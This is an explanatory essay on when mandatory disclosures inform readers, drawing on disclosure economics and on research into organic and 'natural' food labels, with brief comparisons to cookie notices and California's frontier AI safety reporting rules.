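# When Mandatory Disclosures Become Marketing and Stop Informing: Food Labels, Cookie Consent and Frontier AI Safety Documents

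## What a disclosure is meant to do and how to tell whether it informs

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires a seller or developer to publish information about a product and leaves buyers to act on it. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the American practice to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Later laws extended it to company accounts, loans, toxic emissions and nutrition. European law requires websites to tell visitors about tracking cookies, and since January 2026 California has required the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish safety documents. Firms also make many voluntary claims. The law defines some of the terms they use, such as "organic", but largely leaves firms to define others, such as "responsible AI". Any of these statements can be true and still leave a reader no better informed about the product.

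The trans fat line on American food packages worked, though less by informing shoppers than by leading manufacturers to change their products. From January 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required food makers to print the amount of trans fat, a fat that raises the risk of heart disease, in each serving. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff (2007), in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, report that shortly before the rule took effect most consumers did not know whether trans fats were good or bad for them. Manufacturers still introduced 5,459 products with labels advertising low or zero trans fat between January 2005 and September 2007. Some of those products may never have contained any, so the count overstates how much food changed. But people who kept buying the same snack could end up eating less trans fat without reading the label.

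### Why lawmakers choose disclosure

Sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, both sell at the same price, and the seller of the bad product has an incentive to keep buyers uninformed. How serious this is depends on when, if ever, buyers find out. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service follows economists' standard division into search, experience and credence goods. Buyers can inspect search goods before paying, as with the size or color of a fruit. They learn about experience goods by using them, and one can of tuna is enough to judge the brand's taste. With credence goods, they never find out. Nobody can tell by eating tuna whether the boat that caught it killed dolphins, or by eating a carrot whether the farmer sprayed it.

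Buyers can stop buying tuna that tastes bad, but they can't tell from eating it whether the seller lied about harm to dolphins. This is why so many disclosure rules concern credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using a product. Dranove and Jin note that people also can't rely on experience for things they buy rarely, such as open-heart surgery.

Disclosure is also popular for less flattering reasons. Richard Craswell, a Stanford law professor who once worked at the Federal Trade Commission, defends disclosure against critics who hold that it almost always fails, but he concedes in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) that it sometimes gives lawmakers an excuse to avoid harder choices. And where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, a label is a weak tool even if people read it. Some shoppers will pay for free-range chicken, but Golan and colleagues point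 out that chicken coops will not disappear as long as most shoppers buy chicken that isn't free-range. A ban, a production standard or a tax would affect everybody.

### Unraveling

One objection to mandatory disclosure is that if buyers want to know about quality, a good seller has every reason to tell them, so no law is needed. Two 1981 papers formalized this objection in an argument that economists call unraveling.

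Suppose four sellers offer products that look alike. A fully informed buyer would pay $40 for the best, $30 for the next, $20 for the third and $10 for the worst. Each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free. If all four stay silent, buyers will offer the average, $25. The $40 seller loses $15 by staying silent, so it discloses. Buyers now know that the remaining three products are worth $20 on average, and they lower their offer to that amount. The $30 seller then discloses too. The last two products are worth $15 on average, so the $20 seller also discloses. Only the seller of the worst product is still silent, and buyers can infer its quality from that silence.

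Competition encourages this but is not essential. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100, and they know that the seller has counted. The seller may be vague but may not lie. A label reading "at least six apples" must then mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by claiming at least seven. A box with no label must be empty. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best to state the exact number.

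*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same conclusion using a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. If reporting is free and the buyer can detect when something has been withheld, the buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. Taken at face value, this makes disclosure laws redundant, because a law against lying would be enough.

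Dranove and Jin count eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong. One is that disclosure is free. If proving quality costs $6 in the four-seller example, the $20 seller nets $14 by disclosing and $15 by staying in the silent pair, so unraveling stops halfway. The economist Boyan Jovanovic proved in 1982 that, in general, when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. He also showed that a mandate wastes money if cost is the only reason for the silence. In the example, it would make the two silent sellers spend a total of $12 to move $5 of revenue from one to the other.

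Whether a claim can be verified matters as much as the cost of disclosing it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist. No third party can verify the doctor's claim, because nobody has defined "best". Unraveling fails in this case because bad doctors can make the claim as safely as good ones, so patients learn nothing from a doctor's failure to make it.

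The seller must also have the information, and the buyer must know that the seller has it. A mandate can make this condition harder to meet. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a firm that must publish all its findings investigates less. Their example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects.

Firms can also stay silent when a whole category shares the same defect. Before the law required it, food makers published little about the sodium in processed food. Few competed to sell low-sodium products, since cutting salt tends to spoil the taste, so almost none had a favorable figure to start the chain of disclosure. Cigarette makers had a similar reason to say little about long-term harm, because a firm that advertised a slightly less harmful cigarette would have frightened its own customers as well as its competitors'.

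The most important assumption is that readers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested it in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. The sender privately learns a number and can either show it truthfully or show nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more for high ones. By the logic of the apple box, a receiver who sees nothing should guess the lowest number, so senders should reveal every number except the lowest.

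Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld varied with what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough when a number was withheld, and senders knowingly exploited this. These results held in the absence of repeated feedback, which limits the finding, though perhaps less for credence goods, whose buyers get no feedback at all.

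The evidence from markets is mixed. Tuna seems to support the theory: by 2007, according to Golan and colleagues, almost every can sold in the United States had a dolphin-friendly label. The evidence on nutrition labels is harder to interpret. In 1992 and 1993, before these labels became compulsory, almost all salted snacks, cereals, yogurts and margarine spreads already carried them, whatever their nutritional merit. The USDA Economic Research Service counts this against Grossman's argument because only the better products should have had labels. But in the pure form of the argument, every seller except the worst discloses, so near-universal labeling could equally well support it. For other foods, the same research was largely inconclusive.

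Many labels also certify a trait and leave the buyer to infer quality. In *When Market Unravelling Fails and Mandatory Disclosure Backfires*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2021) model a seller who can pay to certify a trait, such as "organic" or a region of origin, that only sometimes accompanies quality. Buyers can spend money or effort to examine the quality itself. A seller of poor goods has a special reason to want the label, since a reassured buyer may not bother to check. When checking takes little money or effort, buyers come to suspect any seller who volunteers the label, so no seller volunteers it.

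If a law now makes the label compulsory, some buyers rely on it and stop examining the goods. Sellers of high-quality products lose profit, and sellers of poor ones may gain. This result comes from a model, with no data to support it, and the paper suggests only that labels on genetically modified food might have worked this way. Unlike the apple box example, the model shows that buyers who are told one fact about a product may stop looking for others.

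### What makes a disclosure informative

A disclosure is informative if it should change a reader's estimate of the thing the reader cares about, given who makes it and how. The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds of "good" after the claim = odds before × (share of good sellers who make it ÷ share of bad sellers who make it)

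Suppose half of all products are good. If 90% of good sellers and 85% of bad sellers make a certain claim, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, and a buyer who sees the claim should raise the estimated chance that the product is good from 50% to about 51%. If 90% of good sellers still make the claim but only 10% of bad sellers do, the ratio is 9 and the estimate rises to 90%. The wording can be the same in both cases, but the claim is more informative in the second because fewer bad sellers make it.

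In the 85% case, a seller who does not make the claim has a 40% chance of being good. The claim's absence therefore lowers a buyer's estimate by ten percentage points, while its presence raises it by one. But only one seller in eight omits the claim, so buyers seldom see this more useful evidence.

A disclosure that good and bad sellers make almost equally often is noise. In the limiting case, which Milgrom calls neutral, a signal is equally likely whatever the true quality, so it leaves every prior estimate unchanged. Whether a disclosure is noise depends on the question. A label might distinguish almost perfectly between farms that spray and farms that do not, but be useless to a shopper who wants to know how the carrots taste.

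A disclosure can also be noise because nobody who could act on it reads it. In one marketing experiment that Golan and colleagues describe, most participants failed to notice a label about genetically modified ingredients until the researchers projected it in large letters on a screen. But intermediaries such as journalists, rating firms and auditors can read disclosures on behalf of people who never will, so a document that no customer opens may still inform the market.

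Some labels serve as status signals, which show what kind of person is buying or what kind of firm is selling, regardless of what they convey about the product. A shopper may like to be seen with ethical coffee, and a company may like to be seen as responsible. This demand can keep a label in use long after it has stopped separating good products from bad.

When no one can verify a good seller's statements, the classic solution is a costly signal, an act that is easier for a good seller than for a bad one. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), where the sellers are workers and the act is getting an education. If studying is harder for less able people, an employer can infer something about ability from a degree, even if the graduate learned nothing useful.

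A warranty works in a similar way. Suppose a seller promises to pay $100 if a machine breaks down. If good machines fail 5% of the time and bad ones 40%, the promise costs the good seller an average of $5 a machine and the bad seller $40. If the promise lets either seller charge $20 more, only the good seller profits from making it. A glossy report that costs both sellers the same and earns both the same doesn't help buyers tell them apart, however expensive it is. Unraveling needs statements that someone can check, whereas a costly signal needs an act that buyers can see and some understanding among them of who would find it expensive.

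### Better choices or better products

The trans fat line on food labels would not have taught shoppers much, yet the food changed. Craswell distinguishes between the static and dynamic effects of disclosure. A disclosure has a static effect when it helps people choose better among the products already on sale, and a dynamic effect when it gives sellers a reason to improve what they sell. One disclosure can aim at both, but each effect requires different evidence. Surveys of what readers noticed and understood bear on the static effect. Testing for the dynamic effect requires comparing the products before and after the disclosure and ruling out other causes of any change.

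Craswell complains that critics of disclosure call it a failure without saying what would count as success. Any disclosure law can pass or fail depending on the standard chosen. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to defenders of disclosure. If they respond to evidence that people don't read labels by pointing to dynamic effects on products, they should provide some evidence that the products got better.

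A small number of attentive people can be enough to produce the dynamic effect. Golan and colleagues observe that a small group of interested customers may justify changing a recipe, as long as the change does not affect taste or price and drive away other customers. This reasoning is much less reassuring when improving the product is expensive or when the published figure is easier to improve than the product.

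### How far the word "mandatory" applies

In the table below, "responsible-AI branding" means the use of phrases such as "responsible AI" in a company's publicity. A system card is a developer's report on the uses, tests, limits and safeguards of an AI product; a model card covers the same things for a single model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The AI rules shown come from a California law, SB 53.

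| Disclosure | Does the law require it? | Who writes the standard? | Who checks? | What does a false statement cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Organic" on US food | No, but a firm that uses the word must meet the rules | US Department of Agriculture | Certifiers that the department accredits | Loss of certification, civil fines |
| "Natural" on US food | No | Largely the firm; the FDA has an informal policy and no binding definition | For most foods, nobody in advance | Mainly the risk of a lawsuit from buyers |
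| Cookie notices in the EU | Yes, for cookies a site does not strictly need | EU law sets the conditions for consent; the site designs the notice | National regulators, often after a complaint | Fines |
| Responsible-AI branding | No | The firm | Nobody as a matter of routine | Usually nothing, unless a regulator or court finds deception |
| System cards | In part: California requires a report with each new frontier model | The law lists topics; the developer chooses the tests | No compulsory outside audit; the state attorney general can sue | For the largest developers, up to $1 million per violation |
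| Safety frameworks | In California, for the largest developers | The law lists topics; the developer sets the thresholds | No compulsory outside audit; the state attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |

Only cookie notices and the two kinds of AI safety document are mandatory disclosures, and the AI documents have been mandatory for less than a year. "Organic" is a regulated claim, so a firm may choose whether to use the term but may not redefine it. "Natural" and "responsible AI" are unregulated claims for most purposes.

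When a claim is optional, the decision to make it can itself be evidence, as in the calculation with 90% and 10%. Once a law compels every seller to publish, good and bad sellers publish alike, so the ratio is one and readers can learn only from the document's contents, not from its existence. Farms choose whether to seek organic certification, so the record of organic labels bears more directly on voluntary AI branding than on a system card that every frontier developer must issue.

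Cookie notices are closer to system cards in one respect, since in both the party that must disclose also designs what the reader sees. But people who see a cookie notice wanted to read a web page and have seconds to decide, whereas a specialist can take time over a system card. Much of a safety framework's content, more than in any of the consumer labels, is a promise about future conduct, which nobody can check on the day of publication.

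## Organic labels and the qualities buyers infer from them

The word "organic" on food describes how a farmer grew a crop or raised an animal, and reveals little about the food itself. In the United States it has had a single national meaning since October 2002. A crop farmer must keep prohibited substances, which include most synthetic pesticides and fertilizers, off the land for three years before the first organic harvest, and may not plant genetically modified seed or spread sewage sludge. Animals must eat organic feed and have access to the outdoors, and the farmer may not give them antibiotics or growth hormones. A manufacturer may call a packaged food organic if at least 95% of its ingredients, excluding water and salt, are organic. The European Union's current regulation, which has applied since January 2022, differs in detail but also sets a 95% threshold for farm ingredients, bars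 genetically modified crops and restricts synthetic pesticides.

Neither standard limits calories, sugar or fat. Neither promises food free of pesticides, because organic farmers may use approved ones, mostly of natural origin.

### How certification works

An American farmer who wants to use the word "organic" first writes a plan covering the farm's fields, seed, pest control methods and record-keeping. The farmer sends it to a private company, nonprofit or state agency that the Department of Agriculture has accredited as a certifier. An inspector visits at least once a year to look at the fields and check the paperwork, and the certifier decides whether the farm passes. Each year the certifier must also test samples from at least 5% of the operations it certifies. Farms that sell no more than $5,000 of organic produce a year must follow the rules but don't need certification. In the EU,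 each country assigns inspections to public authorities, private bodies or both.

Farmers pay for certification, typically between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year, so certifiers earn their income from the farms they may have to fail. Inspectors do much of their checking on paper, because organic farming is a credence quality for them almost as much as for shoppers. A laboratory can find a forbidden pesticide on an apple, but it can't show that a load of pesticide-free corn came from the field named on the invoice.

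The organic label does carry accurate information about pesticide residues. *Are Organic Foods Safer or Healthier Than Conventional Alternatives?* (Smith-Spangler et al., 2012) reviewed the published comparisons and found detectable residues on 7% of organic produce samples, against 38% of conventional ones. The label is therefore informative for shoppers who want to avoid residues altogether, but much less so for those who worry only about residues above the legal limit, because the two kinds of produce differed little in how often they exceeded it. The same review found little evidence that organic food was more nutritious. However, Barański et al. (2014) pooled 343 publications and found more antioxidants and less cadmium in organic crops, so the nutritional question is still open. Neither review gives buyers a reason to think that an organic cookie has fewer calories than a conventional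 one.

### Fraud and the 2024 enforcement rule

In 2019 a federal judge in Iowa sentenced Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, to ten years in prison for the largest organic fraud then known in the United States. Between 2010 and 2017 Constant sold about $142 million of grain, most of which he falsely described as organic. He used the paperwork from his certified fields to sell far more grain than they grew. Much of it became feed for chickens and cattle, so other farmers unknowingly sold non-organic meat and eggs as organic.

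Exposing this required comparing what the fields could yield with what the business sold, because a visit to one certified field could not reveal it. Inspectors must now make that comparison and trace products back along the supply chain under a rule called Strengthening Organic Enforcement, which took full effect in March 2024. The rule also requires certification for most brokers, traders and importers, many of whom could previously handle organic goods without it. Every organic import must have an electronic certificate, and certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients each year.

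It is hard to know how much fraud remains, because successful fraud leaves no record. The residue figures give a rough upper limit for fruit and vegetables. If genuine organic produce never carried residues, and relabeled conventional produce carried them 38% of the time, as other conventional produce does, then relabeled produce would have to make up about 18% of the organic samples to account for the 7% that had residues. The real share is probably much lower, because pesticides drift from neighboring fields and some residues come from substances that organic farmers are allowed to use. This suggests that the organic claim on fruit and vegetables is true most of the time, though the calculation doesn't cover feed grain, where Constant worked.

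### The halo effect

Even when an organic label is accurate, shoppers may draw conclusions from it that the organic standard does not support. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which people who like one quality of a thing also rate its other qualities more favorably, without evidence about them.

In the best-known test of organic labels, Jenny Lee, a graduate student at Cornell University, and three colleagues asked 115 people in a shopping mall to taste and rate pairs of yogurts, cookies and potato chips. One item in each pair was labeled "organic" and the other "regular", but both were the same organic product. The shoppers estimated that the "organic" cookies and yogurt had fewer calories, and on average they offered to pay 23.4% more for the foods labeled organic, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Foods labelled ‘organic’ may seem tastier and more nutritious* (2013). The difference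 for the cookies was 48 calories, according to the American Institute for Cancer Research's *Study* (2013).

Shoppers preferred the taste of the "organic" yogurt and chips but thought the "organic" cookies tasted worse. The researchers suggested this may be because people expect healthy cookies to be less enjoyable. If so, the label made shoppers think of healthy food, and they rated the cookies to match what they expected of it.

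This study warrants caution. Each shopper tasted both versions, and people given two samples with different labels may assume the samples differ. Accounts also differ on the number of participants. Medical Xpress (2011) reported 144 when Lee presented the work at a conference that year. A Cornell committee later found one co-author, the prominent food researcher Brian Wansink, guilty of academic misconduct. By then journals had retracted 13 of his papers, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Cornell finds food researcher Brian Wansink guilty of academic misconduct* (2018), though he denied fraud and intentional misreporting. Giving more weight to experiments from other laboratories is safer.

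Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz, at the University of Michigan, had already run a study in 2010 that avoided side-by-side comparison by having each of 114 students read the nutrition label for only one product, either ordinary Oreo cookies or Oreos "made with organic flour and sugar". Both labels listed 160 calories for two cookies, and the instructions pointed out this number. The students then judged whether the cookies had fewer or more calories than other brands. According to the University of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss*, 38% of those who read about the organic version thought it had fewer, compared with 12% of the others.

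On a scale from 1 (fewer calories) to 7 (more), students gave ordinary Oreos an average score of 5.17 and organic ones 3.94, just below the midpoint. The organic claim therefore led the typical student to see the cookies as about average instead of worse than average, but not as diet food. The students could not check this because they saw the calorie count for Oreos but not for any competitor.

In a second experiment, more than 200 students read about a woman who was trying to lose weight and wanted to skip her evening run. They were a little more willing to excuse her if she had eaten an organic dessert (5.42 on a seven-point scale) than an ordinary one (4.99), though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

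### Replications and their disagreements

In *The calories underestimation of “organic” food* (2019), Besson, Lalot and colleagues in France repeated the Oreo experiment with the same calorie figure and measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor, like the ratio in the formula for revising odds, is the probability of the results if the label had an effect divided by their probability if it had none. Among 151 psychology students, the organic cookies again seemed lower in calories, with a rating of 2.90 against 3.81 for the conventional ones, and the Bayes factor was above 135,000. Among 269 adults from the general public, the gap was smaller (4.47 against 4.96) and the Bayes factor was only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence, although the result was significant by a conventional test. With the two samples combined, the Bayes factor for the label was 195.

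The label accounted for 17% of the variation in the students' answers but only 3% in the general public's. The order of the tasks may explain part of this difference. Before judging the cookies, the students sorted dozens of items, including words such as "natural" and pictures of cakes and salads, under headings such as "organic" and "caloric". This test was designed to measure whether they associated "organic" with "good" or "non-caloric". The adults took a similar test after judging the cookies. Unlike ordinary shoppers, the students had therefore just been prompted to think about organic food and calories.

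The French adults were not willing to pay more for the organic cookies. They offered an average of €1.01 for the organic pack and €1.07 for the ordinary one, and the data favored "no effect" by about six to one. That contradicts the 23.4% premium in the mall experiment, where people had tasted the food and could compare two labels directly. No one in either experiment had to spend money, so neither establishes what shoppers would pay at a checkout.

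The calorie error also changes direction with the type of food. In *Lost in processing?*, Prada, Garrido and Rodrigues (2017) showed 182 Portuguese adults pictures of 32 foods, told them that all were organic, and asked how each compared with its conventional counterpart. Participants thought that organic fruit and vegetables had fewer calories than conventional ones, but that organic versions of processed foods such as hamburgers had slightly more. Because all the whole foods in the pictures were fruit or vegetables, while most of the processed ones contained meat or grain, the researchers repeated the study with 76 students and a better balanced set of 60 packaged foods, including raw fish and canned fruit. The calorie results were the same. Although participants in both studies thought the processed organic foods had more calories, they also expected them to taste better, and those in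 the first study expected them to be healthier.

Besson, Durand and Zerhouni (2025) found nearly the reverse in *The Organic Halo Effect*. Each of 198 French adults rated 20 dishes, and either all of the dishes carried an organic label or none did. On average, the label had no effect on calorie judgments. It lowered them by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for high-calorie dishes such as onion pie, and raised them slightly for low-calorie dishes such as tomato soup. In hypotheses registered in advance, the researchers had predicted the decrease but not the increase.

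In the mall study, Lee's team had found that shoppers who regularly read nutrition labels were less inclined to think the organic foods healthier. In the French sample, however, frequent label readers misjudged the high-calorie organic dishes more than other participants did. If that result is replicated, teaching people to read labels may not prevent these misjudgments, though 198 people are too few to establish differences between kinds of reader.

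Some of these conflicts may come from differences in the questions. Prada's participants knew that every food was organic and compared each one with an imagined conventional version, without seeing a calorie count. The French participants in 2025 saw the calorie counts and compared each dish with "other brands". *New challenges and perspectives on the organic halo effect on calories estimation* (Durand, Besson and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that combines the results of earlier studies, found that people tend overall to judge organic products lower in calories. But this average is hard to apply when the effect reverses from one type of food to another. Several of the meta-analysts had also run the French experiments, so the meta-analysis is not an independent check on those experiments.

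Labels unrelated to farming methods produce similar errors. Palvarini, Stuckler and colleagues (2026), in *Does sustainability marketing make people think food is healthier?*, reviewed 25 studies of environmental and ethical claims on food. In one, American students rated potato chips as healthier when they read on the bag that the maker used wind and solar power. In another, people thought chocolate had fewer calories after reading that the company paid its cocoa farmers well. Across the review, 15 of 30 measures of general healthiness rose with the claim, but only 4 of 13 measures of specific nutrients improved clearly. The effects were more consistent when the claim appeared alone than when it appeared with other information.

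The review left out 19 studies that dealt only with organic claims, on the grounds that buyers already associate "organic" with health, which makes it hard to separate a halo from an existing belief. Many buyers also assume that a "natural" food is organic. Inferring other qualities from an organic label may not be an error, however, because a label can be evidence about things it does not certify. If the companies that seek organic certification also tend to use less sugar, a shopper who knows nothing else about two products would be right to guess that the organic one has fewer calories.

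The objection has some force for Prada's study, where participants had little else to go on. It works less well for the mall study, where the foods were identical, although the shoppers could not know that. It is weakest for the French study of 2025, because the calories were printed next to each dish, so the organic label should have added almost nothing to an estimate of them. Yet even there, participants were comparing the dishes with other brands, whose calorie counts they did not have. People in these experiments used the label to guess facts they lacked, for which it was poor evidence, but none of them misread a calorie count.

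### Labels that other people can see

The clearest evidence that buyers pay for status signals comes from cars. *Conspicuous Conservation* (Sexton and Sexton, 2014) compared sales of the Toyota Prius with sales of other hybrids in Colorado and Washington State. The Prius has a distinctive shape that identifies it as a hybrid, whereas a Honda Civic hybrid looks like any other Civic. Buyers who want only to save fuel should not care about this difference. If some want their neighbors to notice, the Prius should do especially well in places where people admire environmental concern. Sexton and Sexton used local voting patterns to identify such places and found the predicted effect. They estimated that the visible green signal was worth between $430 and $4,200 to a buyer, depending on where the buyer lived.

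These figures depend on the assumption that, after statistical adjustment, nothing else about the Prius appeals especially to people in greener neighborhoods. This assumption is plausible but hard to prove from sales data. A laboratory experiment can change the motive directly, and Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh tried this in *Going Green to Be Seen* (2010). Some students read a story about starting a prestigious job, meant to make them think about status, while others read a neutral story or none. All then chose between a green product and a more luxurious one at the same price. In the status group, 55% chose the green car, compared with 37% of the others. The shifts were similar for a dishwasher and a household cleaner. In later experiments, the effect appeared when people imagined shopping in public but not when they imagined shopping alone online, and it was stronger when the green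 product cost more.

Results from experiments that use short stories like these have not always held up. In *Romance, Risk, and Replication*, Shanks and colleagues (2015) could not reproduce related findings that romantic stories made people spend more conspicuously. They did not retest the green products, but the methods were similar, which is a reason to rely more on the Prius data.

Neither study involved organic food. Most groceries are less visible to other people than a car is, so a status motive would probably matter more for food that people serve to guests or carry in a branded bag than for flour kept in a cupboard.

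### When the law compels the label

Organic labels are optional, so buyers can suspect the seller's motives. When a label is mandatory, they may wonder about the government's motives too. Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein (2019), in *Drawing False Inferences from Mandated Disclosures*, argue that a regulator might require a disclosure because there is evidence that an ingredient is harmful, because it believes people have a right to know what they are buying, or because an interest group pressed for the rule. Shoppers usually can't tell which reason applies, and those who wrongly assume the regulator acted on evidence of harm will read a neutral fact as a warning.

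Suppose a shopper thinks an ingredient has a 5% chance of being harmful, and believes that governments require labels for 80% of harmful ingredients and 10% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a mandatory label should raise the shopper's estimate to about 30%. But if public pressure leads governments to require labels for 60% of harmless ingredients, the correct estimate is only about 7%. The shopper's reasoning would be valid but based on a mistaken belief about how regulators behave.

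The three researchers tested the idea in a survey about food made with genetically modified crops and found that the risk of false inference was real. Congress had passed a law in 2016 requiring a disclosure on such foods, which became compulsory in January 2022. The Department of Agriculture has stated that the disclosure is not about health or safety, and the main scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved foods are less safe than others. But the package carries the word "bioengineered" or a symbol, without the department's explanation of why it is there.

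Evidence from an actual mandate points the other way. In July 2016 Vermont became the first state to require labels on genetically modified food, shortly before federal law overrode the rule. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes Toward Genetically Engineered Food*, compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country and found that opposition to such food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. They suggest that a simple label gave people a sense of control. A survey about a hypothetical mandate may also capture a first reaction, while people who see the label every week on ordinary groceries may stop finding it alarming. However, the Vermont result comes from one small state over a short period, and many of its residents had already debated the issue.

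So a true label can alarm or reassure readers for reasons that have little to do with what it says. Unannounced inspections and better records can catch a dealer like Constant because his statement is false, but they don't help a shopper who draws the wrong conclusion from a true one. Stricter enforcement may even strengthen the halo by making the word "organic" more trustworthy. To find such errors, a regulator has to ask readers what they concluded from the label and check those conclusions against the product.

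## "Natural" and other labels whose standard buyers cannot know

Anyone can look up the rules for calling a food "organic". Most American foods have no such rules for the word "natural", yet shoppers spend more on foods that carry it than on organic ones. In *The Prevalence of the “Natural” Claim on Food Product Packaging*, Kuchler, Sweitzer and Chelius (2023) matched package claims with store sales and found that foods with a "natural" claim made up 16.3% of retail food spending in 2018. That figure includes some packages whose claim described only an ingredient, such as "naturally sourced flavor". Products with the claim accounted for 95.6% of spending on vitamins and meal supplements and 0.5% of spending on potatoes.

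### What the word means in American law

The FDA regulates most foods other than meat and poultry. Under its informal policy, "natural" means that a food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that a buyer would not normally expect to find in it. The FDA counts any added color as artificial or synthetic, even a color made from vegetables. According to the FDA's *Use of the Term Natural on Food Labeling*, the agency did not intend the policy to cover pesticides or other farming methods, and it did not consider whether the word should imply any health benefit.

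The FDA has twice considered replacing the policy. In 1993 it decided against a formal definition because public comments had given it no clear direction (Morgan Lewis, *Use of the Term Natural in the Labeling of Human Food Products*, 2016). In November 2015 it asked the public again. By then it had received three petitions to define the word and one, from Consumer Reports' policy arm, Consumers Union (2016), to ban it from food labels. Federal judges had also asked the agency whether a "natural" food could contain genetically modified ingredients or high-fructose corn syrup. The comment period closed in May 2016, and ten years later the FDA had not begun to write a rule.

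In February 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to a related claim. Its *Letter to the Food Industry on “No Artificial Colors” Labeling Claims* (2026) told manufacturers that the agency does not intend to act against certain claims of this kind on foods free of the dyes it certifies. A snack maker who uses beet juice for color may therefore be able to print "no artificial colors" without FDA action, although the same beet juice can still rule out "natural" under the older policy.

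The Department of Agriculture has a narrower rule for meat and poultry. Since 1982 its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) has accepted "natural" only on products that contain no artificial or synthetic ingredients and are no more than minimally processed. Smoking, freezing and grinding count as minimal processing, but chemical bleaching does not. The label should also carry a short explanation of the word. Producers can approve many routine labels themselves, but the Congressional Research Service's *Meat, Poultry, and Egg Product Labeling* (2025) lists natural-ingredient claims among those that FSIS staff must review before the product goes on sale. The rule does not cover how farmers raise the animals, so "natural" chicken may come from birds that received antibiotics.

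Even a narrow rule leaves room for dispute. In 2005 FSIS accepted sodium lactate, a flavoring made from corn, in "all natural" meat. It then learned that the same amount of sodium lactate can also stop microbes from growing, which arguably makes it a preservative. Hormel, a large meat company, petitioned for a formal definition without exceptions. FSIS's *Product Labeling* (2009) reports that the agency received more than 12,000 comments, most of them identical letters from a campaign about flavoring solutions in poultry, and found no consensus about what "natural" meant to either industry or the public. FSIS asked for more comments, but in 2023, according to Kuchler and colleagues, its regulations still did not define the word.

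### What buyers think it means

Shoppers often treat "natural" as another word for "organic". In experimental chicken auctions that Gifford and Bernard ran in 2011, summarized by Kuchler and colleagues, about two-thirds of participants thought the two labels stood for the same attributes until the researchers gave them more information. Other studies in the summary found similar confusion. In two focus groups run by Abrams and colleagues (2010), people distrusted natural claims in general, yet many believed that "all natural" meat came from animals raised without antibiotics or hormones. Only 15 people took part, but larger surveys have had similar results. The 615 people Skubisz surveyed online in 2017 estimated, on average, that "natural" foods had 18% fewer calories than identical foods without the word. Researchers have found the same halo effect with organic labels.

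People also say they would pay for it. Butler and Vossler (2018) found that 125 participants would pay an average of 20% more for products with the claim. Onken and colleagues (2011) surveyed shoppers in five Mid-Atlantic states and found that they were generally willing to pay more for "natural" food than for organic food, although the organic standard is far more demanding. In a 2017 experiment with 102 people, McFadden and Huffman provided the food industry's own information about "natural" foods. Participants then offered more for organic foods, perhaps because some had thought they could get organic quality from the cheaper label.

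These samples were small, and many of the choices were hypothetical. In 2020, Kuchler and other colleagues looked for the same confusion across the whole market and found that internet searches for "natural food" helped predict purchases of organic food. They reasoned that there would be no such link if shoppers understood the difference between the two labels. But a person newly interested in healthy eating might search for both while knowing the difference, so the auctions are better evidence of confusion.

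The claim carries some information, at least in Switzerland, where the word also lacks a clear definition. *The misuse of “natural” claims on food products* (2025) scored 121 foods that carried the claim on a naturalness index and compared them with foods that did not. In most cases the labeled foods had higher average scores, though some scored low. In a separate experiment, 373 consumers generally judged labeled products to be both more natural and healthier. They were right on average about naturalness, but the index does not directly support their judgment about health.

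### Policing the word in court

Without a rule, American courts decide case by case whether a "natural" label would deceive a reasonable consumer. In 2019 a federal judge dismissed a suit over traces of the weedkiller glyphosate in a "natural" pet food, ruling that no reasonable consumer would expect the word to exclude every trace. Other companies have paid to settle such cases, including PepsiCo ($9 million) and the cereal maker Kashi ($3.99 million) (Lee 2022, *Misleading Labeling and Product Quality*).

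The law firm Perkins Coie's *Food & Consumer Packaged Goods Litigation Year in Review*, which counts all class actions against food and drink companies, whatever the claim, shows a rise from 45 filings in 2010 to 296 in 2024, then a fall to 221 in 2025. Many recent suits concern citric acid, which plaintiffs call a synthetic preservative. On March 31, 2025, a federal court in Illinois dismissed one such suit, over a dip labeled "no artificial flavors, colors, or preservatives," because the plaintiff had only speculated that the acid was artificial. The same day, a federal court in New York found that a similar label on a Pepperidge Farm cheddar snack could plausibly mislead, and held that shoppers need not read the back of a package to correct a misleading front.

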